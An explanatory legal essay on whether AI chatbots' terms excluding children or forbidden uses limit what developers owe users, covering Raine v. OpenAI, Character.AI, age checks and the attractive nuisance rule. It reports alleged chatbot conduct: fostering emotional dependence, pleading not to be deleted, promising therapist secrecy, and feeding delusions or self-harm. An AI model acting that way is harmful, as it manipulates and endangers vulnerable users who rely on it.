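# Duties toward users an AI product excludes in its terms but predictably attracts

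## How an AI product can bar users in its terms and still attract them

Many companies that run AI chatbots use their terms of service to exclude children below a stated age, teenagers without parental consent, or anyone who wants to use the product for a prohibited purpose. These chatbots often have a name, a personality and an affectionate manner, and some of the excluded people use them anyway. Families who believe that a chatbot harmed their child have begun to sue, and courts and legislatures now have to decide what companies owe such children.

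A written exclusion is a statement in a product's terms, label or policy that certain people may not use it, or may not use it in certain ways. An excluded user is someone who does so anyway. The typical case is a twelve-year-old who enters a false birth date, but an adult who uses a general assistant for therapy against its terms is also an excluded user.

### Assistants and companions

An MIT professor introduced the first chatbot, ELIZA, in 1966. Older chatbots followed scripts. Current ones run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue whatever a user writes, and they can hold a conversation on almost any subject and in almost any character.

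Companies offer general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as assistants for writing, study and work, while AI companions are meant to keep users company. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), an interview study with American parents and developmental psychologists, describes AI companions as digital characters that their makers want users to become emotionally attached to. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, also distinguishes companions such as Character.AI from general assistants.

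In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) define an AI companion as any AI system that provides companionship to a person, whatever its designer intended. By that definition, ChatGPT is a companion to someone who confides in it every night. Knox and colleagues note that people already use ChatGPT and Claude for therapeutic and social support.

"AI companion" here means a chatbot designed or used mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. The definition includes use because that makes it more useful for questions of harm. A company writes its exclusions around the use it has in mind. If only design counted, the maker of a homework assistant could answer that it never offered friendship to anyone, even if some people used it mainly for that.

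Character.AI, which opened in 2022, is discussed more than any other product in this debate. Its users invent characters with their own personalities, or borrow them from popular culture, and publish them for others to talk to. Its owner, Character Technologies of California, filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026 and has since chosen a buyer that plans to keep the service running.

### Features that invite attachment

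An engaging feature is a design element that invites emotional attachment. The main ones are easy to recognise:

- A persona. A character on Character.AI can be a friend, a mentor or a romantic partner, as Common Sense Media found when it tested the app.
- A position of trust. Consumer groups tested a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist, and it sent them the line "Anything you share here stays just between you and me". Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, takes the exchange from a court filing by state attorneys general.
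- Memory of the user. A companion with stored notes can ask on Tuesday how Monday's exam went.
- A voice. Spoken replies make the exchange feel like a phone call.
- Expressions of affection, such as "I missed you" when the user opens the app.
- The first move. On Chai AI, a role-play app, a character will usually send an opening message as soon as the user taps on it, according to eSafety's *Chai AI*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator.
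- Flirtation and sexual role-play. xAI added a character of this kind to its Grok app in 2025.
- Constant availability. The companion answers at three in the morning, and the relationship has no natural point at which it ends.
- Pleas to stay. Users of the companion app Replika have written of guilt at deleting or neglecting a companion, and some companions have produced messages describing themselves as hurt by the prospect or afraid of it.

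Companies sometimes advertise the effect openly. Character.AI's slogan, according to eSafety, is "AI that feels alive". Knox and colleagues report that the developers of XiaoIce, a companion with millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement.

These features can also do good. The parents and experts in the study by Yu and colleagues thought a teenager might use a companion to rehearse real relationships and learn social boundaries. Knox and colleagues, who give one of the fullest catalogues of harmful traits, present most of their causal links as hypotheses for others to test. The claim that these features attract the people the terms exclude needs separate support, because a child might start using a product for homework help and keep using it for the conversation.

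### Four kinds of written exclusion

The simplest exclusion is a minimum age. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January 2026, sets it at 13, or at any higher age a user's country requires for consent to such a service.

OpenAI's terms also require ChatGPT users under 18 to have permission from a parent or guardian. Its *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, add that the teenager must ask the parent to read the terms. Neither document includes a step in which the parent confirms anything to OpenAI. The terms may therefore permit one fifteen-year-old and bar another with an identical account, depending on whether a parent gave permission, and OpenAI doesn't see whether one did.

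A ban on certain uses, by contrast, applies to what a person does. OpenAI forbids "illegal, harmful, or abusive activity", binds users to a separate set of usage policies, and tells them not to treat the chatbot's output as a substitute for professional advice. Other clauses of this type may explicitly name self-harm or therapy. An adult with a valid account can become an excluded user halfway through a conversation by changing the subject. When a ban covers self-harm, the person who breaks it is also the person in danger.

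The last kind of exclusion is harder for users to see because it is in a contract between businesses. Many businesses build apps on a model rented from a large developer, and the developer's contract passes its exclusions on to them. Under OpenAI's *Business Terms*, a business customer may not let minors use the services without a parent's consent, and may not send OpenAI the personal information of children under 13. A child who talks to a character in a small app has never agreed to this contract and has probably never heard of it. The business that built the app, which may have only two people, is responsible for keeping the child out.

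An AI product's terms often include both an exclusion, which restricts who may use the product and how, and a limit on liability, which restricts how much the company will pay if something goes wrong. In its American terms, OpenAI offers the service "as is" and, as far as the law allows, caps its total liability at $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. A user of the free version would get at most $100 under that clause. OpenAI offers European consumers the same product with the same minimum age, but accepts responsibility for loss that was reasonably foreseeable when the user agreed to the terms.

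### Where the age lines fall

It can be hard to tell whom an AI product excludes. Public guides disagree about Character.AI's minimum age, so parents can hardly be expected to know it. The product's current terms are dated 27 August 2025, and ConductAtlas, a site that archives such documents, found them still in place in October 2026. Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, gives the minimum age in them as 13, or 16 for citizens and residents of the European Union. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, gives it as 16 without that distinction.

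Two months after the date on those terms, and after several lawsuits, Character.AI announced that it would end "open-ended" chat with its characters for everyone under 18 by 25 November 2025, with a limit of two hours a day until then, Fortune (2025) reported. Teenagers could still make stories and videos with the characters. An American fifteen-year-old could therefore hold an account under the terms but be barred from the feature that made the app famous.

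OpenAI moved toward separate versions on 19 August 2026, when it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which has extra filters for content that promotes self-harm, violence or eating disorders. Koh (2026) reports in *mandate age checks on ai chatbots to protect minors* that OpenAI automatically puts registered users in a teen account if its system detects that they are under 18.

| Product | Who is excluded | From what | Date of the rule | Source |
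|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Under 13, or under a higher national minimum | The whole service | 1 January 2026 | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT | Ages 13 to 17 without a parent's permission | The whole service | 1 January 2026 | OpenAI |
| Other companies' apps on OpenAI's models | Minors without a parent's consent | The OpenAI services in the app | Undated | OpenAI |
| Character.AI | Under 13; under 16 in the EU | An account | Terms of 27 August 2025 | Internet Matters |
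| Character.AI | Under 18 | Open-ended chat | 25 November 2025 | eSafety |
| Chai AI | Under 18 | The whole service | Undated | eSafety |

Different products exclude different people. A fourteen-year-old with a parent's permission may use ChatGPT, but may not chat freely on Character.AI and may not use Chai AI at all. Some makers exclude no school-age children. The toy company Curio, for example, sells stuffed animals that talk using a language model and are intended for children as young as three.

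An app store's age rating can also invite children to use a product, and it may be the only label a parent looks at. Knox and colleagues note that when xAI launched its companions, one of which was built for sexually explicit role-play, the iPhone version of Grok was reportedly rated suitable for twelve-year-olds.

How a company learns a user's age matters as much as the age limit it sets. For years, companies usually asked users to type in their age or tick a box, and didn't check the answer. *Willful Disregard Knowledge Standard CPA* (2025), a report on Colorado's privacy law, lists self-declaration at sign-up among the age-related practices it identified in a study of Roblox, TikTok and Character.AI. Hwb warned that users could easily enter a fake age on Character.AI. A child who truthfully entered an age below the limit saw a notice about a problem with the sign-up, and could presumably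 guess that the problem was their age.

Age assurance means checking or estimating a user's age by any method, from identity documents to inference from behaviour. Character.AI introduced a staged version in late 2025, at first only in the United States. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, the company first analyses account data and asks nothing more of users who appear to be adults. A user flagged as possibly underage can dispute the result with a selfie. If the selfie fails, an outside firm called Persona asks for an identity document. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a similar system, in which OpenAI predicts a user's age and the user can verify it through Persona, for instance with a live selfie. Meta, Google, TikTok and Roblox were all stepping up their efforts to identify children's accounts by September 2026, according to ABC News' *Social media companies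 are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026).

Character.AI is being sold through bankruptcy court. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that any buyer would need effective age checks. They counted 2.1 million American accounts with a declared age under 18. The company has responded, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that no accounts of under-18 users will go to the buyer. The court is due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December 2026. If a teenager entered an adult's birth date and no later check caught it, their account would presumably be transferred as an adult's.

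### The legal vocabulary

Terms of service are a contract, but most of the argument over excluded users concerns tort law, under which courts can order compensation for civil wrongs whether or not the parties made an agreement.

The central tort is negligence, which is harm caused by failing to take the care the law required. The injured person must first show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming them. Without that duty, the claim fails however careless the defendant was. The injured person must also show that the defendant breached the duty by doing less than a reasonably careful person or company would have done, and that the breach caused the injury. If the same thing would have happened anyway, the claim fails.

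Under strict product liability, a seller can be liable for injury from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. The defect may be in the design, either because a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger or because the product is more dangerous than ordinary users would expect.

Lawyers also distinguish intended users, for whom the maker designed or marketed the product, from foreseeable users, whom the maker should expect whether or not it wants them. A thirteen-year-old on an adults-only companion app is not an intended user but may well be a foreseeable one.

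People disagree about how far a written exclusion should reduce what a developer owes to someone who predictably uses the product anyway. Some think it should count for a great deal, because a company ought to be able to decide whom it serves. Others apply the attractive nuisance rule from land law to engaging features. Under that rule, a landowner can be liable to trespassing children hurt by a dangerous artificial condition on the property. Supporters of product liability see no need to borrow this rule, because the law of defective products already protects foreseeable users. Still others want statutes and regulators, rather than judges and juries, to decide how much a written exclusion should count.

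## The view that written exclusions should limit a developer's duties

Some people think an AI company's terms deserve the same respect as a car rental firm's refusal to serve drivers under 21, or a cinema's refusal to sell a ten-year-old a ticket to a horror film. On this view, someone who uses the product in breach of its terms can expect less from the company than the customers it agreed to serve, and in some cases nothing. OpenAI has made a version of this argument in its defence against a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

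### The case for respecting the terms

No company has to offer a chatbot, so one that does can surely offer it only to adults. Suppose a developer builds an app for writing horror fiction and bars children because its characters might frighten or mislead them. If a court then treats every child who signs up as a customer, the developer owes care to the people it tried to turn away, and it gained nothing by considering the risk to children in advance.

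The weak point of this view is its assumption that a company's right to exclude people also limits what it owes those who use the product anyway. A bar may refuse to serve a sixteen-year-old, but if the barman serves him, an "adults only" sign is a poor defense.

A company with hundreds of millions of users can't know them personally, and a child who lies about their birth date has falsified the one piece of information the company asked for in order to protect children. It seems unfair to blame the company for believing the child, and worse that the child would have a claim because the lie worked.

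Relying on a lie has to be reasonable, though. In California, a shop that sold alcohol to a minor has a defence if it asked for identification and relied on a document that looked genuine. Asking "are you 21?" is not enough, and a typed birth date is much more like an answer to that question than like an identity document. Conversations with a chatbot can also give evidence of a user's age after sign-up. Someone who claims to be 30 may ask for help with eighth-grade algebra and complain about being grounded. OpenAI now predicts users' ages, so it has more evidence than the age they declared.

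Defenders of written exclusions also argue that parents are better placed than companies to protect teenagers. A company has to write one rule for millions of them, while a mother knows whether her son is anxious or has just lost his grandfather, and she can take his phone away at night.

Two families' experiences suggest that parents can do less than this argument assumes. A.F. (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of A.F* that her teenage son came to serious harm through Character.AI even though she had set screen time limits and parental controls and kept him off social media. Apple's app store rated the app suitable from age 12. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer, is suing OpenAI over the suicide of his fifteen-year-old son in April 2026. The boy had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023, when he was at most 13. "We were not worried," his father says in The San Francisco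 Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Both parents are parties to lawsuits, and no court has tested their accounts. But parents can only guard against dangers they know about, and the company usually knows more about its product's dangers than they do.

The last argument is that a broad duty to children could restrict what adults can use. If a company owes full care to every child who might use its product despite the terms, its safest course is to make the whole product fit for a twelve-year-old. Adults would then lose dark fiction, frank answers about sex and perhaps any long conversation about grief. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the US Supreme Court struck down a Michigan law that banned selling the general public books that might corrupt minors, because it left adults with only what was fit for children. A broad duty of care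 could have the same effect through lawsuits.

There is some evidence that protections for vulnerable users can make a product worse for others. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that restrictions added for mental health reasons had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. Altman has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is probably true. The argument is strongest against a duty to make one product safe for everyone. A duty to take reasonable steps could be much narrower. OpenAI's separate version for teenagers suggests that a developer can protect them without giving adults the same product, although telling the two groups apart reduces privacy and access.

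### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. They allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, that it became his closest confidant within a few months, and that he was telling it about suicidal thoughts by late autumn. They claim that the product's design was defective, that OpenAI failed to warn of the danger, and that it was negligent in both the design and the failure to warn.

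The Raines blame engaging features of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time: a memory that stored intimate details, displays of human-like empathy, flattery, prompts to keep talking and constant availability. They say Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April.

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and relied on its terms in several ways:

- Age and consent. At 16, Adam was old enough for the service but needed a parent's permission to use it.
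- The ban on self-harm. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm".
- Misuse. OpenAI said that Adam's own "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" caused or contributed to the harm.
- Limits on liability. OpenAI cited the clause in which users accept that they use the service at their own risk.

In its answer, OpenAI also denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It said that Adam had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, had looked for information elsewhere, and had told the chatbot about people who ignored his requests for help. That defence does not depend on the terms.

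The list of misuses is easy to overinterpret, because lawyers tend to include every defence they might want. A defendant who leaves one out of its answer may lose the right to raise it later. "Unforeseeable use" still looks like the hardest item to defend. A manufacturer can escape liability for a misuse it had no reason to expect, but OpenAI had a written rule against this one, and companies usually forbid only uses they can foresee.

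Defenders of written exclusions can reasonably object to treating a ban as proof that the company foresaw the danger. A company that considers a danger and forbids it would then be worse off in court than one that never mentions it, and lawyers would advise their clients to write less. But the Raines don't need the ban to prove foresight in their case, because they allege that OpenAI had been giving ChatGPT instructions about self-harm since 2022.

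The biggest problem for OpenAI's reliance on its terms is that it allegedly instructed ChatGPT to continue conversations that the terms forbade users to have. According to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI at first programmed ChatGPT to refuse when a user asked about self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, it allegedly replaced the refusal with an instruction to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and never to change the subject or leave the conversation. It also told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm. In February 2025, the Raines say, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and asked the model to take extra care instead.

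There may have been a good reason for the change, because a flat refusal can leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to. But a reason to allow the conversation also makes it harder to blame a boy for having one. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called OpenAI's response "disturbing" and said it faulted Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

The Raines also argue that OpenAI could have enforced its ban. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes their claim that the company could spot and stop dangerous conversations, and reports their allegation that it already used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material. The consent rule has a similar weakness, because OpenAI doesn't see whether a parent has agreed.

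### Where the case stands

By early December 2026 there was no reported ruling on whether OpenAI's terms are a defence, and most of the year had been spent on procedure. On 3 February, in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy joined twelve suits from several counties in a coordinated proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, No. 5431. OpenAI supported coordination, while Matthew Raine opposed it. Murphy put all twelve cases on hold until a trial judge took over, which also stopped further challenges to the pleadings.

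Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the cases. In August he approved a leadership team of four co-lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the families and other plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft is also a defendant. The San Francisco Focal reported that the proceeding had grown to 33 suits by 1 December.

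OpenAI argues in these cases that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would exempt it from strict product liability. If Schulman agrees, the plaintiffs will have to rely on negligence. The written exclusions might then matter more, because the jury would judge whether OpenAI behaved reasonably, and that behavior includes the rules it set for users.

A federal court could reach some of the same questions first. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a suit about a man who killed his mother and then himself, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports.

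Eight state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states count the app's 12+ and 13+ age labels among the measures that made it falsely appear safe. A company that presents an age limit to parents as a protection may find it hard to argue later that the child was responsible for following it.

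### What terms can do in law

A company can ask a court to treat its terms as the user's consent to the risk. An adult who signs a waiver before a skydiving lesson usually gives up the right to sue for ordinary carelessness. But in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the California Supreme Court held that a release didn't protect the city against a claim of gross negligence, an extreme departure from ordinary care. A mother had signed the release so that her disabled daughter could attend a city summer camp, where the girl drowned. California courts have also refused to let waivers defeat strict product liability claims.

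A chatbot's terms are a much vaguer warning than a skydiving waiver. Someone who signs the waiver knows they could die in a fall, but a user who reads that a chatbot's output may be inaccurate has little idea that months of conversation could deepen a depression.

Under comparative fault, which doesn't depend on a contract, a jury divides responsibility between the parties by percentage and reduces the compensation to match. If it values a user's loss at $1 million and puts 30 per cent of the fault on the user, the company pays $700,000. California adopted the rule for negligence in 1975 and extended it to strict product liability in 1978.

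A lawyer for an AI company could present a breach of the terms as evidence of the user's fault, but it would only be evidence, because a company's rules aren't law. Juries compare a child's conduct with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age and experience, so they would presumably assign little fault to a sixteen-year-old who ignored a clause that few adults read. They might assign more to a fourteen-year-old who lied to get past an age check. Nobody knows how juries will divide fault between a chatbot's maker and a user who was suicidal.

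Comparative fault is probably the best legal tool for someone who thinks a user's lie about their age should count. It lets a false birth date reduce what the company pays without excusing the company altogether.

A developer can also limit its liability more crudely, by capping how much a user can claim. Adam Raine paid for a ChatGPT subscription, and at $20 a month OpenAI's cap would have limited his claim to $240 at most. California law does not let a company use such a clause to escape responsibility for fraud, deliberate injury or breaking the law, and a cap binds only people who validly agreed to it.

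An arbitration clause sends a dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a judge and jury. It doesn't formally change the company's duty, but the hearing is usually confidential and creates no precedent. If every family with a claim against an AI company went to arbitration, courts would have few chances to decide what these companies owe to excluded users.

### Why terms bind minors weakly

The oldest obstacle to this view is that children can generally cancel their contracts. In California, a minor may cancel most contracts before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. If the minor dies during that period, the heirs or personal representative may cancel instead, so the Raines could try to cancel whatever terms Adam accepted. Many, but not all, American states let minors cancel even if they lied about their age.

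Companies reply that a child can't keep the benefits of an account while rejecting its conditions. A federal court in Virginia accepted a similar argument in 2008, when it held high school students to the terms of a plagiarism-checking website they had used. The argument has some force against a teenager who still chats every day and wants to cancel only the arbitration clause, but much less against one who has closed the account, or against the parents of one who has died.

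A new class action, *Doe v. OpenAI*, goes further and argues that there is nothing to cancel. A parent suing as Jane Doe filed it in federal court in San Francisco on 13 October 2026, on behalf of two children in Hawaii aged 12 and 16. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Federal Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) describes the complaint, which objects to how OpenAI collects children's data. Doe says children only have to give a name, say they are at least 13 and click "Continue" to open an account.

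Her lawyers rely on two California statutes. One provides that a minor's statement that a parent has consented "shall not be considered to be consent". The other bars minors from making certain contracts, including those about personal property that isn't in their immediate possession or control. The lawyers argue that a child's data falls under the second statute, and that OpenAI's terms, including the arbitration clause, are therefore void from the start for anyone under 18.

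The difference between a void contract and one that a child may cancel matters a great deal in a class action. If the contract is void, no child has to do anything to escape it, so the lawyers can ask for one ruling for everyone who clicked "Continue" while under 18 since November 2022. They say this holds whatever age the child typed in. Their ambitious argument depends on the court treating data sent to a chatbot as property outside the child's control. They acknowledge in the complaint that nobody has asked California's courts to apply these laws to an AI company before.

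Even a complete victory for Doe wouldn't establish that OpenAI owes children a duty of care. She wants restitution for the data, including a stake in the company, and doesn't claim anyone was hurt. But a win would make it much harder for OpenAI to use its terms against a child who was hurt.

A.F.'s testimony describes how these clauses can affect a family before any court decides whether they are valid. She sued Character Technologies in December 2024. She testified that the company forced the family into arbitration, citing a contract that her son had supposedly signed at 15 and that capped its liability at $100. She said the company made clear that she would spend years in appeals if she resisted. When she filed for arbitration to try to void the contract, it refused to take part. It also made her son give evidence while he was in a mental health institution, against the advice of the people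 treating him.

This is one side's account of a bitter dispute. If it is accurate, the clause delayed the boy's family by months even though he might have been able to cancel it, and the company had good reason to invoke it.

The other child in A.F.'s lawsuit was 11. Against a child that young, a company would have to argue that its terms barred the child from being a user, and yet that the child had agreed to them as a user. Perhaps a court could accept both claims, since a person can break one rule while promising to obey the others, but it would be strange to make that argument to an 11-year-old.

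### Contract claims and tort claims

A written exclusion can completely defeat one kind of claim and be almost irrelevant to another. Say a fifteen-year-old pays for a year of a companion app that bars everyone under 18, and the company discovers her age and closes the account. If she sues the company for breaking its promise to provide the service, she will lose, because the age limit means it never promised to serve fifteen-year-olds.

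Now suppose the companion encouraged her to stop eating, and she sues in tort over the injury. Tort law can impose a duty of care on people who never promised it, as it does on two drivers who meet at a junction, so it is not a defense that the company never agreed to look after her.

The terms can affect a child's injury claim in two ways. They might contain a waiver or a cap on damages, which she can probably cancel. They might also contain an age limit, which could have warned her parents or could help show that the company took some trouble to keep children out. She can't cancel the age limit's value as evidence, but the company has to show that the limit did some good. "Adults only" in large letters on the download page could influence a parent, while the same words in the fourteenth paragraph of the terms almost certainly wouldn't.

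In the Raines' case, OpenAI could therefore tell the jury that it had rules against what Adam did, even if it failed to show that he had agreed to anything. The jury could then consider how seriously OpenAI itself took those rules.

Adam's parents never clicked "Continue", and they are suing partly on their own behalf. In California, however, a valid waiver by the person who died can also defeat the family's claim. The waiver's validity matters most when that person was an adult.

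### Adults whose use the terms forbid

Adults can't use their age to cancel a contract, and many of the lawsuits against OpenAI are over harm to adults. Fortune reported that of the seven suits two advocacy groups filed together in November 2025, six were on behalf of adults and one was on behalf of a seventeen-year-old. Four of the seven people had died by suicide.

The later cases allege a range of harms. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say months of conversation with ChatGPT brought on psychosis, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them. A man with bipolar disorder alleges that the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy say she died after ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy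 Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

The case for respecting the terms is near its strongest when a healthy adult reads OpenAI's warning about professional advice and asks ChatGPT a medical question anyway. That person understood the warning and made a choice, and the law normally leaves adults to bear the consequences of their choices. A jury could reasonably assign them much of the fault.

Psychosis and severe depression affect the judgment a person in a crisis would need to follow a written exclusion. Contract law lets people cancel agreements they made without the mental capacity to understand them, but incapacity is far harder to prove than age, and many people who fall ill while using a chatbot were well when they accepted the terms.

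Doe's complaint quotes Altman as saying that people, especially young people, use ChatGPT as a therapist and a life coach. A company can't easily call a use unforeseeable if its chief executive has described it in public, even if its terms exclude that use.

In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) think this pattern is general. They argue that AI companion companies sell emotional connection while disclaiming responsibility for users' emotional outcomes, and that users bear the consequences of systems only the companies control. They interviewed 20 adults who had used companions for four months to five years. The researchers recruited them from Reddit groups about AI companionship, so the interviews can show how committed users see the problem but not how common it is.

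Ignorance is a much weaker excuse when a company bans a use rather than a group of people. A company that bars children may not realise that a user is 12, but one that bars conversations about self-harm still receives every message in them, and its own product writes the replies. Tech Observer reports that Paul Hebert, who sued OpenAI in May 2026, says ChatGPT caused him psychological harm and alleges that the company failed to respond to four notifications about suicide in 2025.

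OpenAI would dispute that having a user's messages is the same as knowing what he will do. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that in September 2026 the company asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit over a mass shooting at a university, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone. That argument is fair when a user hides his plans, but less convincing when he states them.

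The two kinds of ban also call for different enforcement. A company can enforce an age limit by keeping children out. An adult who mentions suicide is still a customer and may use the chatbot to discuss any other subject under the terms. Shutting that person out may cut off the only conversation they are having. Some of the people Eom and colleagues interviewed described safety mechanisms that stigmatised the users they were supposed to protect. So a duty toward adults in crisis would have to concern how the chatbot responds, and a company can't discharge it by pointing to the rule the user broke.

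Sometimes the right response is to ban the person. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot had fed his delusions about her. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until at least 6 May, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports. In her *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), she had also asked the court to make OpenAI ensure that he hadn't opened new accounts. Locking a known account is easy, but recognising the same man under another name is much the same problem as recognising a twelve-year-old who gave a false birth date.

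## The attractive nuisance rule: how landowners came to owe care to trespassing children

A "no trespassing" sign is a written exclusion, like one in a product's terms of service. Since the nineteenth century, courts have had to decide what a landowner owes a child who comes in anyway, and the main American answer is the attractive nuisance rule.

### What a landowner owes to trespassers

In most American states, a landowner's duty to visitors depends on why they are there. A shopkeeper has to take ordinary care to keep the shop safe for customers. A burglar who falls through the shop's rotten floor will usually get no compensation, because the owner only has to avoid injuring trespassers deliberately or through extreme carelessness. Judge Nebeker (1981), in *Holland v. Baltimore & OR Co*, adds an exception for a "hidden engine of destruction". The usual example is a spring gun, a firearm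 rigged to shoot intruders. In 1828, an English court made a landowner pay for injuries caused by one.

The law has good reasons for owing trespassers so little. Most people stay off land that isn't theirs, and it would be expensive to make every shed and ditch safe for the few who don't. The rule also protects generous owners. If owners who let neighbours cut across a field had to make it safe for them, a cautious owner would chase them off. The railway's lawyers made this point to the House of Lords in *Cooke v Midland Great Western Railway Company of Ireland* (1909), quoting a judge's warning against forcing people to be "churlish about their rights".

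But the rule is fair only if trespassers could have chosen to stay out, which is hard to say of a four-year-old.

### The cart and the turntable

In the English case *Lynch v Nurdin* (1841), a servant left his employer's horse and cart in a street where children were playing. A seven-year-old boy climbed on the wheel, other children disturbed the horse, and the boy got hurt. The judges agreed that a jury should decide whether the servant had been careless. Lord Denman, the Lord Chief Justice, said it was negligent to leave a dangerous thing where somebody would very probably set it in motion and injure someone else. The employer therefore couldn't escape liability by blaming the children, because the servant should have expected their mischief.

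The boy in *Lynch* had no right to climb on the cart, but he was allowed to be in the street, so the case didn't settle what would happen on private land.

The American rule began with an accident on a railway turntable, a revolving piece of track that workers used to turn locomotives round. In March 1869 six-year-old Henry Stout walked with two older boys to the railway depot in Blair, Nebraska, with no particular plan. One of the boys suggested playing on the turntable, about a quarter of a mile away on unfenced railway land. Two of them began to turn it, and when Henry tried to climb on, the moving rail crushed his foot against the fixed one.

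A jury awarded him $7,500. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award in *Railroad Company v. Stout* (October Term 1873), in an opinion by Justice Ward Hunt. Hunt accepted that a railway owes less care to a trespasser than to a passenger, but said it could still be liable to the trespasser for negligence. The trial judge had told the jurors to find for the company unless it had reason to expect that children would come to the turntable and get hurt there. One employee had seen boys playing on it and told them to stop, but he never told the people in charge of it.

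The turntable should also have had a heavy iron latch to hold it still, but the latch had broken and nobody had replaced it. Hunt thought small boys probably wouldn't have bothered to lift a latch weighing eight or ten pounds, and that replacing it would have cost the railway very little. He called the evidence "not strong" and the negligence "slight", but left the decision with the jury.

Hunt required Henry to show only that the railway should have expected children and could have protected them cheaply, not that the turntable had lured him onto its land. American courts took another sixty years to return to a similar rule.

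Meanwhile, turntables kept injuring children. Twelve-year-old Jerry Fitzsimmons lost a leg in a turntable accident in Kansas in 1873, after his father sent him to fetch the family cow. His father had warned him about trains but may not have known about the turntable. The Kansas Supreme Court upheld an award against the railway in 1879.

*Cooke*, the Irish case, came thirty years later. A child of four or five went through a well-worn gap in a railway company's fence to play on an unlocked turntable. A statute required the company to maintain the fence, and its staff knew that children used the gap. The House of Lords, then the highest court for Britain and Ireland, held that a jury could find the company negligent and restored an award of £550.

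### Holmes and the poisoned pool

In 1910 a zinc company demolished its works on the edge of Iola, Kansas, and left an open cellar behind. The cellar collected water that looked clear but, as the company knew, contained sulphuric acid and zinc sulphate from the works. On a hot day in July 1916, two brothers aged eight and eleven, whose family was travelling and camping in the area, went into the water and died of the poison. Men who pulled them out also fell ill, one for two weeks.

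The parents won before a jury and again on appeal. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes (1922) reversed the award in *United Zinc & Chemical Co. v. Britt*. He began with the ordinary rule that owners may assume people will obey the law and keep out. He said that children have no more right to enter than adults, and that their age alone doesn't oblige an owner to expect them.

Holmes allowed one exception. An owner who invites people in must not lead them into a trap, and he was willing to treat a strong enough temptation as an invitation to children who "follow a bait as mechanically as a fish". But children must notice the temptation before it can attract them. It was doubtful that the boys could have seen the pool from anywhere they were allowed to be, and there was no evidence that it had led them onto the land or that other children often went there. The company therefore owed the boys no duty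 of care.

Under the allurement requirement, the child must have been drawn onto the land by the very thing that caused the injury. This is logical if the owner's duty depends on an invitation, because nobody can accept an invitation they haven't received, but it is hard to defend as a way of protecting children. If one boy is drawn onto the land by a poisoned pool he sees from the road, and another finds the pool while chasing a dog across the lot, only the first has a claim, even though the water is equally poisonous to both and the same fence would have saved either of them.

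Henry Stout himself might not have met the requirement, since he set out for the depot and the boys thought of the turntable later. Holmes explained that case by noting that railway employees knew children played there and that nothing visibly separated the turntable from a nearby road.

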